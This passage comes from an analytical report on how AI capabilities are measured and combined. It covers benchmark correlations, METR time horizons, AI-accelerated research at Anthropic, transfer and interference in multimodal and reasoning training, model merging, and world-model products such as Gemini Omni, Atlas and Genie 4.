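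Tests also become less informative once most models score above 90%. The remaining differences then come largely from ambiguous questions and luck, so correlations with other tests fall even if nothing about the models has changed. Krakauer estimates that scores on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, are levelling off at about 94%. MMLU was one of the four tests in the comparison by period, so this levelling off may explain some of the apparent decline in the general factor.

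Most of the benchmarks use text, and models seem to depend on it. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models written and pictorial versions of three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the solver completes a pattern. People averaged 81% on the pictorial puzzles, but a small group scored only about 44% on the written ones. The models did better with the written puzzles. Another test involves searching boxes for hidden tokens without looking in the same place twice. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 from pictures alone and 0.99 when it also had a written description. The description added no information, so much of the difficulty lay in working from pictures.

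Models' overall scores on the three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, which supports a general factor. But scores on the pictorial pattern puzzles alone had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. They were strongly correlated with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another test of visual puzzles, although only six models had taken both. Standard benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to this kind of visual reasoning, which is probably closer to what a robot needs than the skills tested by a chemistry exam.

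### Putting people on the same scale

No single scale can rank the difficulty of tasks correctly for both people and models. Most people score nearly perfectly on some visual puzzles and hardly better than chance on PhD-level science questions, while many models do the reverse.

In August 2026, researchers extended Epoch AI's index from one skill to four and added nine levels of human performance, from average people to committees of experts. They modeled each benchmark as drawing on the four skills in different proportions, which they estimated from the scores. This model predicted scores held back from the analysis much better than a single scale did.

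The researchers named the four skills after the tests most closely associated with them. "Fluid intelligence" covers abstract and visual puzzles, such as predicting from a picture where a ball will fall. Models had probably passed the average person on it but were still behind experts. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, they had probably passed every human level, including the committees. On agentic capabilities, which involve carrying out long tasks, the best models were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist. The results for the last skill, answering older sets of questions, are uninformative because nobody had run most of those tests on recent models.

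Models lead experts in science partly because their knowledge is broader. On one set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions, the best model got 95% right and experts in the field got 81%. Skilled people from other fields got 22%, slightly worse than guessing. A model trained on text from many fields has a large advantage on such a test, but that doesn't mean it can run a chemistry laboratory better than a team of chemists.

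The analysis is good evidence that one scale is too few when people are included, but weak evidence that the right number is four. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test and test-taker had a score. Repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of skills until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on visual puzzles.

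The analysis worked best when it assumed that a strong skill could make up for a weak one. A version that assumed a test requires every skill at once did not converge on an answer. Weak abilities could still be bottlenecks at work, even if strong ones make up for them in tests, because benchmark designers usually try to isolate one ability, whereas a job combines many.

### How fast time horizons are growing

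Comparing rates of progress requires a common unit, and percentage scores are a poor one because a point on one test may represent far more progress than a point on another. In Krakauer's data, scores on the competition maths test rose by about 34 points a year and scores on MMLU by about nine, but maths did not necessarily improve four times as fast.

METR's time horizons, which Tadepalli's model also uses, measure tasks by how long they take humans instead. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon for a 50% success rate had doubled every 196 days over the whole history of language models, and every 131 days since 2023. By November, the doubling time was about 3.6 months and public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the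 horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.6-fold at the 196-day rate.

The trend is more reliable than the horizon of any particular model. Few tasks are long enough to challenge the best systems, so a handful of successes can greatly change a model's estimated horizon. For example, METR could only place Claude Opus 4.6's horizon between 5 and 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

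*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. The reanalysis did not test whether METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks. This would make those tasks seem shorter than they are, and the distortion would grow as models improved.

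These figures apply mainly to software and similar work in which a computer can check the answer. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, which needs a quick and reliable way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, but it warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

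METR's November update included some of that harder work. Models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation (making a program or process perform as well as possible). They were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Designing a good test requires deciding what is worth measuring, which is also a large part of choosing a research project.

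### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and results from unreleased models. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

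The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

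METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of it. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave far higher estimates of AI's usefulness, and some thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers little weight because people had not thought much about them, and because one person's work can speed up without the whole company speeding up as much.

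Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of rapid takeoff who complained that the report "is missing too much". METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

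The finding is still relevant to the mathematical models, several of which assume that AI will speed up AI research well before it can do everything else. That appears to be happening. But the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it could rise twice as fast while judgement, research taste and physical skill improved no faster than before. A single index of progress would then become less representative of overall capabilities during the period when it was rising fastest.

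### Whether the gaps are closing

In real work, agents' success rates vary widely even within AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that success rates between August and October were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. "Coding" is therefore too broad to treat as one capability, since an agent can do very well on coding benchmarks and still fail at three-quarters of the tasks in one branch of software engineering.

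Even so, the agents improved quickly. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. If success declines with task length along the usual S-shaped curve, these figures imply that the time horizon for OpenAI's own research grew from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours. It doubled roughly every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tasks. In October it was only about a twelfth of METR's longest horizon.

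The calculation is crude, partly because the horizon is below the two-hour lower limit in March and only just above it in October. OpenAI may also judge success more strictly than METR's automatic checks do. But the slower growth fits Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real workplaces and that the gap is growing. Naam finds that the length of task that agents at OpenAI complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

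So the gap between checkable tasks and messy ones is probably widening, in that the horizon for checkable tasks is growing by a larger factor each year. But AI is still improving quickly at messy work. Doubling a success rate in seven months is fast progress, and work that is out of reach this year may soon be routine. METR's tests of judgement are too new to show how quickly that gap is changing.

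Visual and physical reasoning look different. In the four-skill analysis, the best models were improving steadily towards expert level on visual puzzles, with no sign of slowing down. Gemini's smaller jaggedness index, described earlier, also came from a weak visual score catching up with a strong maths score. Models still compare better with people in science than in visual puzzles, and solving a visual puzzle, such as predicting where a ball will land in a drawing, is still far from a physical skill such as catching a ball.

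None of the tests in these studies requires a machine to move anything, so they provide no comparable measurement for robotics. METR's unit, the time a task takes a person, would also be misleading for physical tasks. A person can pick up a cup in two seconds, so METR's scale would rank this as far easier than an hour of programming, but it is hard for robots for reasons unrelated to how long it takes. A general factor of 75% or 90% among text-based tests gives no estimate of how much a better language model would help a robot pick up a cup.

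## Training experiments: does one skill help another?

To test whether training on code makes a model better at visual puzzles, a researcher can train two models that differ only in whether they have seen code, then give both the puzzles. Benchmark scores can't distinguish this effect from developers paying to improve both skills. These experiments are expensive because each comparison takes at least two training runs and often dozens, so most of the models are far smaller than the ones companies sell.

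### Text and images in one network

Training a model on one kind of data can also make it worse on another, which researchers call interference. The model stores what it learns in a limited number of adjustable values, called parameters, and different skills may compete for them.

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, looked for both transfer and interference. They trained their models from scratch, because an existing language model would already have skills that the images didn't teach. One model saw 520 billion tokens of text, where a token is a fragment of a word or a patch of an image. Others saw the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data, mostly visual. Adding video without captions made the model no worse at predicting ordinary web text, and perhaps very slightly better. Adding captioned images made it slightly worse, which the researchers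 suspect was due to the unusual language of captions rather than the images themselves.

The combined model also performed well for the amount of computation used to train it. With a training budget of 10²¹ calculations, its perplexity was 13.3, compared with 13.6 for a text-only model. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The combined model's images also matched people's requests more closely than those of a model trained only to generate images, scoring 0.622 against 0.598 on one test.

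The Chinese company Alibaba made a similar comparison for its *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025). It trained a text-only model, a vision-only model and an "omni" model that handles text, images and audio, all of the same size and with matched data and computing power. The omni model was no worse at language than the text-only model, and learning from text substantially improved its performance on images and audio. Alibaba could afford to run this comparison at only one model size.

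Images seem to help language less, but the effect may grow with scale. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained some models on 250 billion tokens of text and others on the same text plus up to 75 billion tokens of multimodal data. The models used between 71 million and 3 billion parameters for each token. Average scores on 16 text tests barely changed, but models that had seen images did better on written puzzles about mazes and maps. The smallest models hardly benefited, and the benefit grew with model size. The models that had seen images had also trained on 30% more data, as the same group acknowledges in *More Than Seeing* (2026), so extra training may explain part of the gain.

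Wu and colleagues also estimated how much more computing power a model trained on both text and images needs to predict text as well as a text-only model. It needed 4.7% more in total with one multimodal token for every ten text tokens, and 16.9% more with three. The multimodal data equaled 10% and 30% of the amount of text, so these figures imply that the models needed about 5% and 10% less training on text. That reduction offset only part of the computing power used on the multimodal data.

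Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, found more interference. They ran 268 experiments on text, images and audio, with models of 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters, and expressed the effect of one kind of data on another as a change in how much data the model effectively has:

effective text = actual text × e^(vh)

Here h is the share of images in the training data, and v is positive if they help with text and negative if they interfere. The estimate of v was −0.558. If a company trains a model on a trillion tokens of text and 100 billion tokens of images, h is 1/11, and the text helps only as much as about 950 billion tokens would without the images. Text interfered with images about as much. Images interfered even more with audio, while audio had no reliable effect on text or images.

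Competition for parameters does a second kind of harm. If text makes up a tenth of the training data, the model predicts it as well as a text-only model with 66% as many parameters would. The figure is 47% for images and 19% for audio. The harm shrinks as models grow. In the fitted formula, giving a model ten times as many parameters cuts the harm to its text predictions by more than half. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) traces a similar idea, the "competition barrier", to research from 2023. The barrier is the scale beyond which the benefits of mixing data outweigh the competition.

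Part of the disagreement between these studies comes from treating vision as one skill. Khandelwal and colleagues tested describing and drawing images separately, and found that training on text helped models describe images (v = +0.40) but interfered with drawing them (v = −0.72). Tong and colleagues found that training on text helped with drawing too. The results may differ because Tong's models generate an image by gradually removing noise, while Khandelwal's predict it piece by piece, the way language models predict text.

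### What the network shares

The difficulty of the data also matters. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes experiments at Meta that combined ordinary web text with increasingly complex images. Plain coloured backgrounds reduced text perplexity by 0.21 compared with training on text alone, while natural photographs raised it by 0.08. A plain blue square contains no information about language, so the improvement can't come from shared knowledge. It may come from a side effect on the training process, so a small gain isn't necessarily evidence of transfer.

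The same researchers then varied which parts of the network text and images shared. Modern language models alternate between attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. When text and images shared both kinds of layer, the model was worse at both tasks than separate models. When they shared only the attention layers, it was better at both. Separating everything removed both the harm and the benefit of sharing. The best network therefore had separate feed-forward layers and shared attention layers, making it partly modular even though it was trained end to end.

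Networks can also develop this structure by themselves. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward layer contains many small networks called experts, and the model learns which few to use for each token. Tong and colleagues trained one with 256 experts in each of these layers. Most experts came to specialise in text and some in images, and the later layers had more experts that handled both. The model used largely the same experts to describe images as to draw them. This resembles Ngo's suggestion that AI could grow parts that nobody designed or could sell separately. Khandelwal and colleagues found no such division in their models, but those had only 16 experts to choose from, which may have left less room to specialise.

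Timing matters to any company that plans to add vision to a finished language model. In the Meta experiments, models that trained only on text for longer before images were added did worse on nearly all visual tasks. This is partly expected because the total amount of training was fixed, so the models that started on images last got only a fifth as much visual data as models that trained on images from the beginning. A fairer test kept the amounts of text and images the same and changed only the order. Models trained on everything at once did better on visual tasks than models trained on one kind of data after another, in any order.

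The Meta researchers call one cause "vision laziness". Among models given the same amount of visual training, those trained on more text beforehand relied less on the images and more on the surrounding text. Such a model might call an unripe banana yellow because text usually describes bananas that way. Companies can still add vision late, but the resulting visual system may be weaker than if they had trained on text and images together from the start.

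### Predicting what a camera will see

Tong and colleagues also directly tested combining a language model with a world model. They trained a model to predict a moving robot's next view from four frames from its camera and a movement written as text, then used the predictions to plan short routes. The plans improved more when they added 50 billion tokens of ordinary video to 50 billion tokens of navigation data than when they doubled the navigation data. Captioned images and plain text also helped, but less than video.

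Another test kept the total training data at 200 billion tokens and varied the share that came from navigation. The plans were nearly as good with 1% navigation data as with much larger shares. Nearly all the useful training was therefore general, much like the invented example where a shared model accounted for 99.9% of the cost of automating the first task. But much of the benefit came from video, so a company that has trained a model only on text would still need to do that part of the training. Steering a camera through a room is also simpler than handling objects, where a small error in the grip can ruin all the later steps.

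Some visual knowledge doesn't transfer even between closely related tasks. The Meta researchers generated simple scenes of coloured shapes and removed one concept at a time from either the drawing examples or the descriptions and questions. A model that had learned about yellow only by answering questions could not draw a yellow object. Knowledge of size, number and spatial position did transfer from answering questions to drawing. Only counting transferred from drawing to answering questions, and only slightly.

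When trained further to recognise a colour or shape, models that had already drawn it learned much faster than models that had never seen it. Their average accuracy during this training was 13 to 27 percentage points higher. A benchmark run before the extra training would not have shown this benefit, so a lack of immediate transfer doesn't mean that a company has to train the new skill from scratch.

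### From maths to other tasks

Developers can train a finished language model on maths with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, or with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B on maths questions alone, once with reinforcement learning and once with imitation. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a competition maths test from 13% to 56% and its score on a coding test from 30% to 41%. Imitation raised the maths score nearly as much, to 52%, but lowered the coding score to 22%. Imitation also lowered the model's score for following instructions from 69% to 42%, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. Among more than 20 models from other developers,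 gains also transferred more widely in those trained with reinforcement learning.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with the same Qwen model and with Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Their scores, in per cent, show that the result depends on the model as well as the method:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen, rewards | Qwen, imitation | Gemma before | Gemma, rewards | Gemma, imitation |
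|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 75.5 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 80.9 | 82.9 | 80.3 |
| Coding | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| PhD-level science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |
| Using tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |

On the 14 tests outside maths, reinforcement learning improved Qwen on eight and Gemma on four. Imitation improved Qwen on four and Gemma on none. So it is fairly safe to say that reinforcement learning does less damage than imitation, but not that training on maths makes a model better at everything.

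Some apparent transfer is only better answer formatting. On a planning test, Huan and colleagues recorded a rise from 10.7% to 65.4%, while Cheng and colleagues, starting from the same model, recorded one from 54.3% to 66.1%. The trained models scored almost the same, so the gains differ mainly because the untrained model scored much lower in the first study. It may have known many of the answers there but failed to give them in the form the marking program expected. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a clear case of this, in which a model scored only 13% on a maths test largely because it ignored the answer template.

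To examine how the training changed Qwen's reasoning, Cheng and colleagues had the original and trained models answer each of 240 questions 16 times and grouped the answers by strategy. The original used an average of 3.24 strategies per question and the trained model 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the original had not tried on that question. They infer that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model chooses strategies it already has, so maths training helps with another task if both need the same strategies, and hurts if it crowds out strategies the other task needs. On a tool-use question, for example, the trained model made the right request, then carried on as though working through a long problem and repeated the request, which the test counted as an error.

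If this is right, the skills that reinforcement learning can bring out depend heavily on what the model learned earlier. But making a rare strategy common can still be very valuable. The original Qwen solved 34% of problems in a planning puzzle when given 1,024 attempts at each, and the trained model solved 51%. On the table's maths test, the original solved slightly more problems with that many attempts (97.8% compared with 96.6%), but the trained model was far better on its first attempt.

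Other pairs of skills give equally mixed results. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that maths training barely helped with code and science, and made larger models worse at logic puzzles. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles with no maths, and the share of very hard maths problems it could solve in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. When Cheng and colleagues added about 5,000 coding problems to 48,000 maths problems, Qwen's score on a maths competition rose from 33% to 46%. Training on one skill can therefore help a lot with another, but researchers can't yet reliably predict when it will.

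Reasoning can even transfer from text to sound and video. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) describes omni models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters that got better at reasoning about audio and video after training on written problems alone. But their perception got worse, and they needed some training on real audio and video to preserve it.

### Robots with and without the web

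DeepMind's Gato (2022) was an early attempt to train one network to hold conversations, caption images, play video games and control a robot arm. Robot developers have since moved to vision-language-action models, which are usually trained first on images and text from the web and then to produce movements.

The company Physical Intelligence tested how much web data contributes to *π0.5* (2025), its model for controlling household robots. It trained one version on robot and web data and another without the web data. The difference on the main household tasks was not statistically significant. But the version without web data was significantly worse when asked to handle kinds of objects that were not in its robot training data. It was also worse at choosing the next step in a longer job, such as picking up a plate while tidying a kitchen.

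ByteDance's *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025) says that training on web-style images and text alongside robot movements lets its robot handle unfamiliar objects and follow instructions involving unfamiliar concepts. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026) likewise found that images with text, and data from other kinds of robots, substantially improved performance on unseen tasks. However, adding training on the robots' movements converted into word-like tokens did not help, and made performance on unseen tasks worse.

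These results suggest that web data helps a robot identify the object people mean more than it helps the robot move its hand. If someone asks for the mug with a cartoon cat on it, captions can help the robot find the mug, but they contain little about how tightly to hold it. Data from other robots may contain more of that information. These comparisons probably understate the web's overall contribution, because π0.5 and GR-3 start from networks already trained on web data, and the comparisons remove it only from later training.

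### Joining models after training

If different skills interfere during training, a company can train them separately and combine the results. Suppose it makes two copies of a model, trains one on maths and the other on code, and then adds both sets of changes to the original:

merged model = original + a × (maths model − original) + b × (code model − original)

The company does this for every parameter, using a and b to weight each set of changes. The merging itself takes very little computing power.

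*HR-Merge* (2026) compares specialist, jointly trained and merged models on eight visual tasks. With a small vision model, the eight specialists averaged 90.5%, the jointly trained model 88.9%, and the merged model 85.2%. With a larger one, the averages were about 94%, 93.5% and 92.6%, so merging came much closer to joint training. The comparison is approximate because the joint training figures come from another group's experiments. The specialists scored highest at both sizes, which suggests that these tasks interfered with one another more than they helped.

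Merging can also match joint training in language models, at least in easy cases. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two specialists, two ways of merging them and a jointly trained model, all based on an 8-billion-parameter model, and found no statistically significant difference. But the specialists had trained on easier and harder versions of the same kind of work, and the 168-task test could not detect small differences.

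*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) tested more varied skills, comparing five specialists with models that combined their skills. Merging and joint reinforcement learning both worked well, but the merged model mostly solved the same problems as the specialists, while the jointly trained model differed more from them in which problems it solved. The researchers conclude that some abilities arise only when tasks improve one another during training. If they are right, a company that merges specialists keeps their skills but misses some of the transfer between them.

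Joint training isn't always better in practice. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company model that needed to follow instructions, call software functions and answer general questions. When developers trained all three skills together, the model optimized for the other rewards and got worse at following instructions, so they trained three specialists and merged them. How well merging works also depends on details that developers are still working out, such as how long to train the specialists. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) found that simple averaging works badly if the specialists have trained for too long, while methods that keep only some of the changes from training work best with specialists trained well past the point where they perform best on their own.

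These methods combine models that started as copies of the same network. They can't join one company's language model to another company's world model with a different design, because the two models' parameters don't correspond. Yudkowsky's point about two AIs storing the concept of an apple in different languages still applies there.

Companies can connect unrelated models instead of merging them. A router can send each request to the most suitable model, or a language model can call another model as a tool, as in Nano Banana Pro. Each model keeps its full abilities but doesn't improve from the others' training. The models can also share only what fits in the messages between them, which was Ngo's worry about dividing up complex tasks. The merging studies don't measure how much worse connected models perform than a single model.

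### Which skills transfer, and at what scale

Training on text helps models a lot with understanding images, and training on ordinary video helps them a lot with predicting what a moving camera will see. Training on reasoning often improves performance on other reasoning tasks, including some that involve sound and video, but the effects vary greatly between models. Training on images helps much less with language. Transfer is weakest from reasoning to perception, and from web data to the movements of a robot that already knows its task. A better language model would therefore probably help a robot decide which cup to pick up, but would help it much less with gripping the cup.

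Most of the models in these experiments were small, with fewer than 15 billion parameters, while some open models have about a trillion. Tong and colleagues' comparison at 10²¹ calculations used about 1/20,000 of the computing power that outside estimates give for GPT-4, released in 2023. Several trends suggest that larger models would combine skills more easily. As models grew, competition for parameters fell, images helped more with written spatial puzzles, and merging came closer to matching joint training. But maths training made larger models worse at logic puzzles, so this may not always hold.

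Tong and colleagues found that, in ordinary networks, the ideal amount of visual data grows faster with model size than the ideal amount of text. Their formula implies that the ideal ratio of visual data to text is about 51 times as high for a model with a trillion parameters as for one with a billion. For mixture-of-experts models, their figures imply a factor of about ten. Khandelwal and colleagues found no such imbalance, but found that a third pass through the same images was worth only 23% as much as new images. If Tong's estimate holds at larger sizes, a company that enlarges its models without collecting far more video would improve the models' language faster than their understanding of physical scenes, even if each skill helped the other.

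## Product record: world models and language models

Companies disclose much less about how they train commercial models than researchers do about their experiments. World models and language models are a useful pair to follow because they started as separate products and several companies have since tried to combine them. If capabilities merge gradually, partial combinations should go on sale before complete ones.

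### Three designs and what they are good for

Fei-Fei Li calls "world model" one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today", according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). The main designs differ in whether they predict pictures, 3D geometry or an abstract summary of a scene.

Video generators predict pictures, and an ordinary one turns a request into a finished clip for a film-maker or advertiser. An interactive one, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, can't make the whole clip in advance because the user decides where to go next. It generates 24 frames a second, each based on the earlier frames and the user's keyboard commands. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) explains that language models generate text in the same way, piece by piece. Developers can sell interactive video as entertainment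 or use it as a practice environment for robots and software agents.

Small errors build up in this design because each frame is part of the input for the next. If every new frame had a one-in-a-thousand chance of moving or altering a cup on a table, the cup would have a 24% chance of staying unchanged for one minute and about a 1% chance for three.

A 3D scene model avoids this problem by storing the cup's shape and position, so the cup is still there when the camera returns. World Labs' first commercial product, Marble, makes 3D scenes that game studios, designers and robotics companies can download and load into their own software. But a stored scene doesn't predict what happens when someone pushes the cup, so another program usually has to calculate that. Google's *Project Genie* similarly contrasts Genie 3 with "static 3D snapshots".

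LeCun prefers a design that predicts compressed versions of video frames instead of producing pictures or scenes. One network compresses each frame into a list of numbers, and a second network predicts the next list from the current one and a proposed action. During training, the prediction has to match the compressed version of the actual next frame. The lists can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the flutter of each leaf on a tree, and keep others, such as the position of a cup. Developers have to prevent the first network from compressing every frame into the same list, because the predictions would then always match but contain no information about the video.

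A robot could use such a model to compare possible actions and choose the one with the best predicted result. Customers can't view the model's predictions, so LeCun's company, AMI Labs, can't sell them as films or games. Its most likely customers are companies that build robots and other systems that act.

### The money behind separate world models

World Labs, which Li co-founded in 2024, had raised $1.23 billion by February 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Why AMD is buying World Labs*. AMI Labs has also raised over $1 billion. Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion* notes that Nvidia invested in World Labs even though it was already developing its own world models. In September, AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares, nearly seven times what the start-up had raised. CNA's *AMD to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs in $8.2 billion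 bet* reports that the companies expect to complete the deal by the end of 2026.

These sums show that investors expect world models to be valuable, but not that customers are already paying much for them. The analyst Patrick Moorhead, quoted in Financial Express' *‘Godmother of AI’ is now AMD’s chief scientist*, called the AMD deal "a talent and model-insight buy, not a revenue play". AMD wants to know what kinds of models its future chips will have to run, and that knowledge could be worth paying for even if Marble never made a profit.

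The separate market may also be short-lived. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* describes a wave of takeovers, including the carmaker Rivian's purchase of Third Dimension to simulate tests of self-driving cars and Amazon's talks to buy Decart. Customers could lose their choice of independent suppliers before anyone builds a network good at both language and physical prediction.

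### Gemini Omni: one network, as far as anyone can tell

In May 2026, Google launched Gemini Omni Flash, the first of a family of models that can create "anything from any input", according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni*. Google had previously used separate architectures for video (Veo) and images. MediaPost's *Google I/O Reframes Gemini, Nods To New Model* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, presented Omni as a single model that would handle both.

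Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes "a transformer-based model" trained on text, images, audio and video. Modern language models are also built on transformers, a type of neural network. Google co-founder Sergey Brin went further in an interview covered in Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI*, saying that Omni was "just the same, you know, Gemini" and "trains exactly the same way". This may be a rough description, since Brin also told his audience that they had probably had more time to play with Omni than he had.

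Omni is therefore probably one network, but its model card describes the architecture in only one sentence. Mostly the same parameters could interpret the request and draw the video, or Google could have joined two parts and trained them together. In the Meta experiments, text and images helped each other when they shared some layers and interfered when they shared all of them, so a commercial omni model may well have partly separate parts.

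Google has expanded Omni's capabilities gradually. At launch it produced only video with sound. Version 1.1 could also reply in text, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview*. kv.by's *Google DeepMind выпустила ИИ-модель Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* reports that version 1.2, released in November, makes clips of up to 15 seconds instead of 10 and costs 30% less, at 7 cents per second of video. Google promised at launch that Omni would eventually produce images too, but Google DeepMind's *Model cards* shows the company was still updating Nano Banana, its separate image generator, in October.

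Omni still has trouble with physics. Google acknowledged in May that Omni struggled with complex motion, consistency between edits and accurate text. Six months later, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), Google was still working on fast sports scenes and complex physics.

These weaknesses and the price matter less to an advertiser than to a company training robots. At Google's November rate, a 15-second advert costs $1.05, while 1,000 hours of video for robot training would cost $252,000 and would not respond to the robot's movements. Google presumably pays less to run its own model, but an outside company might be better off filming real robots.

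### Atlas: one network for everything visual

World Labs announced Atlas in September 2026. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes the model as a single transformer that the company trained from scratch to work with text, images, video and 3D, so it was not made by adding vision to a finished language model. Atlas gives each picture a position in 3D space, then generates what a camera would see from another position. It can produce up to a minute of video, or an explicit 3D scene that other software can use.

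In one demonstration, World Labs gave Atlas a ground-level photo of a garden and had it generate an aerial view. Atlas reproduced the garden but made up everything around it. A second photo let it place the cottage next door correctly, and a third let it place the main house. World Labs says two or three photos are typically enough for a faithful result. It also says that Atlas outperformed the best models trained only for 3D reconstruction in its own comparison, which would fit Shah's prediction that broader systems would eventually overtake specialised ones at most tasks.

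Atlas combines several visual skills with each other, but not with the skills of a chatbot. It accepts text instructions and can draw legible words in a picture, but the main tasks World Labs lists for it all produce images, video or 3D scenes. These tasks do not include holding a conversation or writing code. They also do not include predicting what happens when an object is pushed, although World Labs promotes Atlas as a way to turn videos of real places into simulations for robots. Invented details are harmless in a film, but a robot maker would need to know which parts of a scene Atlas had copied and which it had made up, because a delivery robot could plan a route to a house that does not exist.

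### Genie 4: separate models working together

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. It is still a separate model from Gemini, but it relies on several Gemini models. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, one of these, Omni, "anchors simulations in real-world appearance and behavior", while others do the reasoning that keeps a scene coherent. Google doesn't explain how Omni does this. Omni might have supplied training data or a starting network, or it might run alongside Genie.

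Google has disclosed more about how a language model steers Genie. According to Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash divides a goal into steps and monitors the video as Genie generates it, checking whether each step has worked. It changes the plan if a step fails or the user interferes. In a robotics demonstration, the newer Gemini 4 Argon planned how a humanoid robot would play checkers and passed the steps to Genie as text captions. Genie then generated a video of the robot carrying them out.

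This is close to Drexler's picture of separate services working together, and Ngo's objection partly applies. A caption can specify which piece the robot should move but can hardly convey how the piece should feel between its fingers. Less information is lost in the other direction, because Gemini receives the video itself rather than a written summary. The robot in the demonstration was simulated, so the video is no evidence that a real one could have made the move.

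Objects in Genie 4 still change or drift, especially in long sessions or after several edits. The model has trouble with scenes in which several people or agents interact, and it can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. Published figures for session length range from about one minute to "a few minutes". Mynavi News gives the lower figure and adds that Google has extended Genie 3's sessions to up to three minutes. Genie 4 is more realistic than Genie 3, has sound and works more closely with Gemini, but if the one-minute figure is right, Genie 3 is better for longer exploration.

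### Inputs have merged faster than outputs

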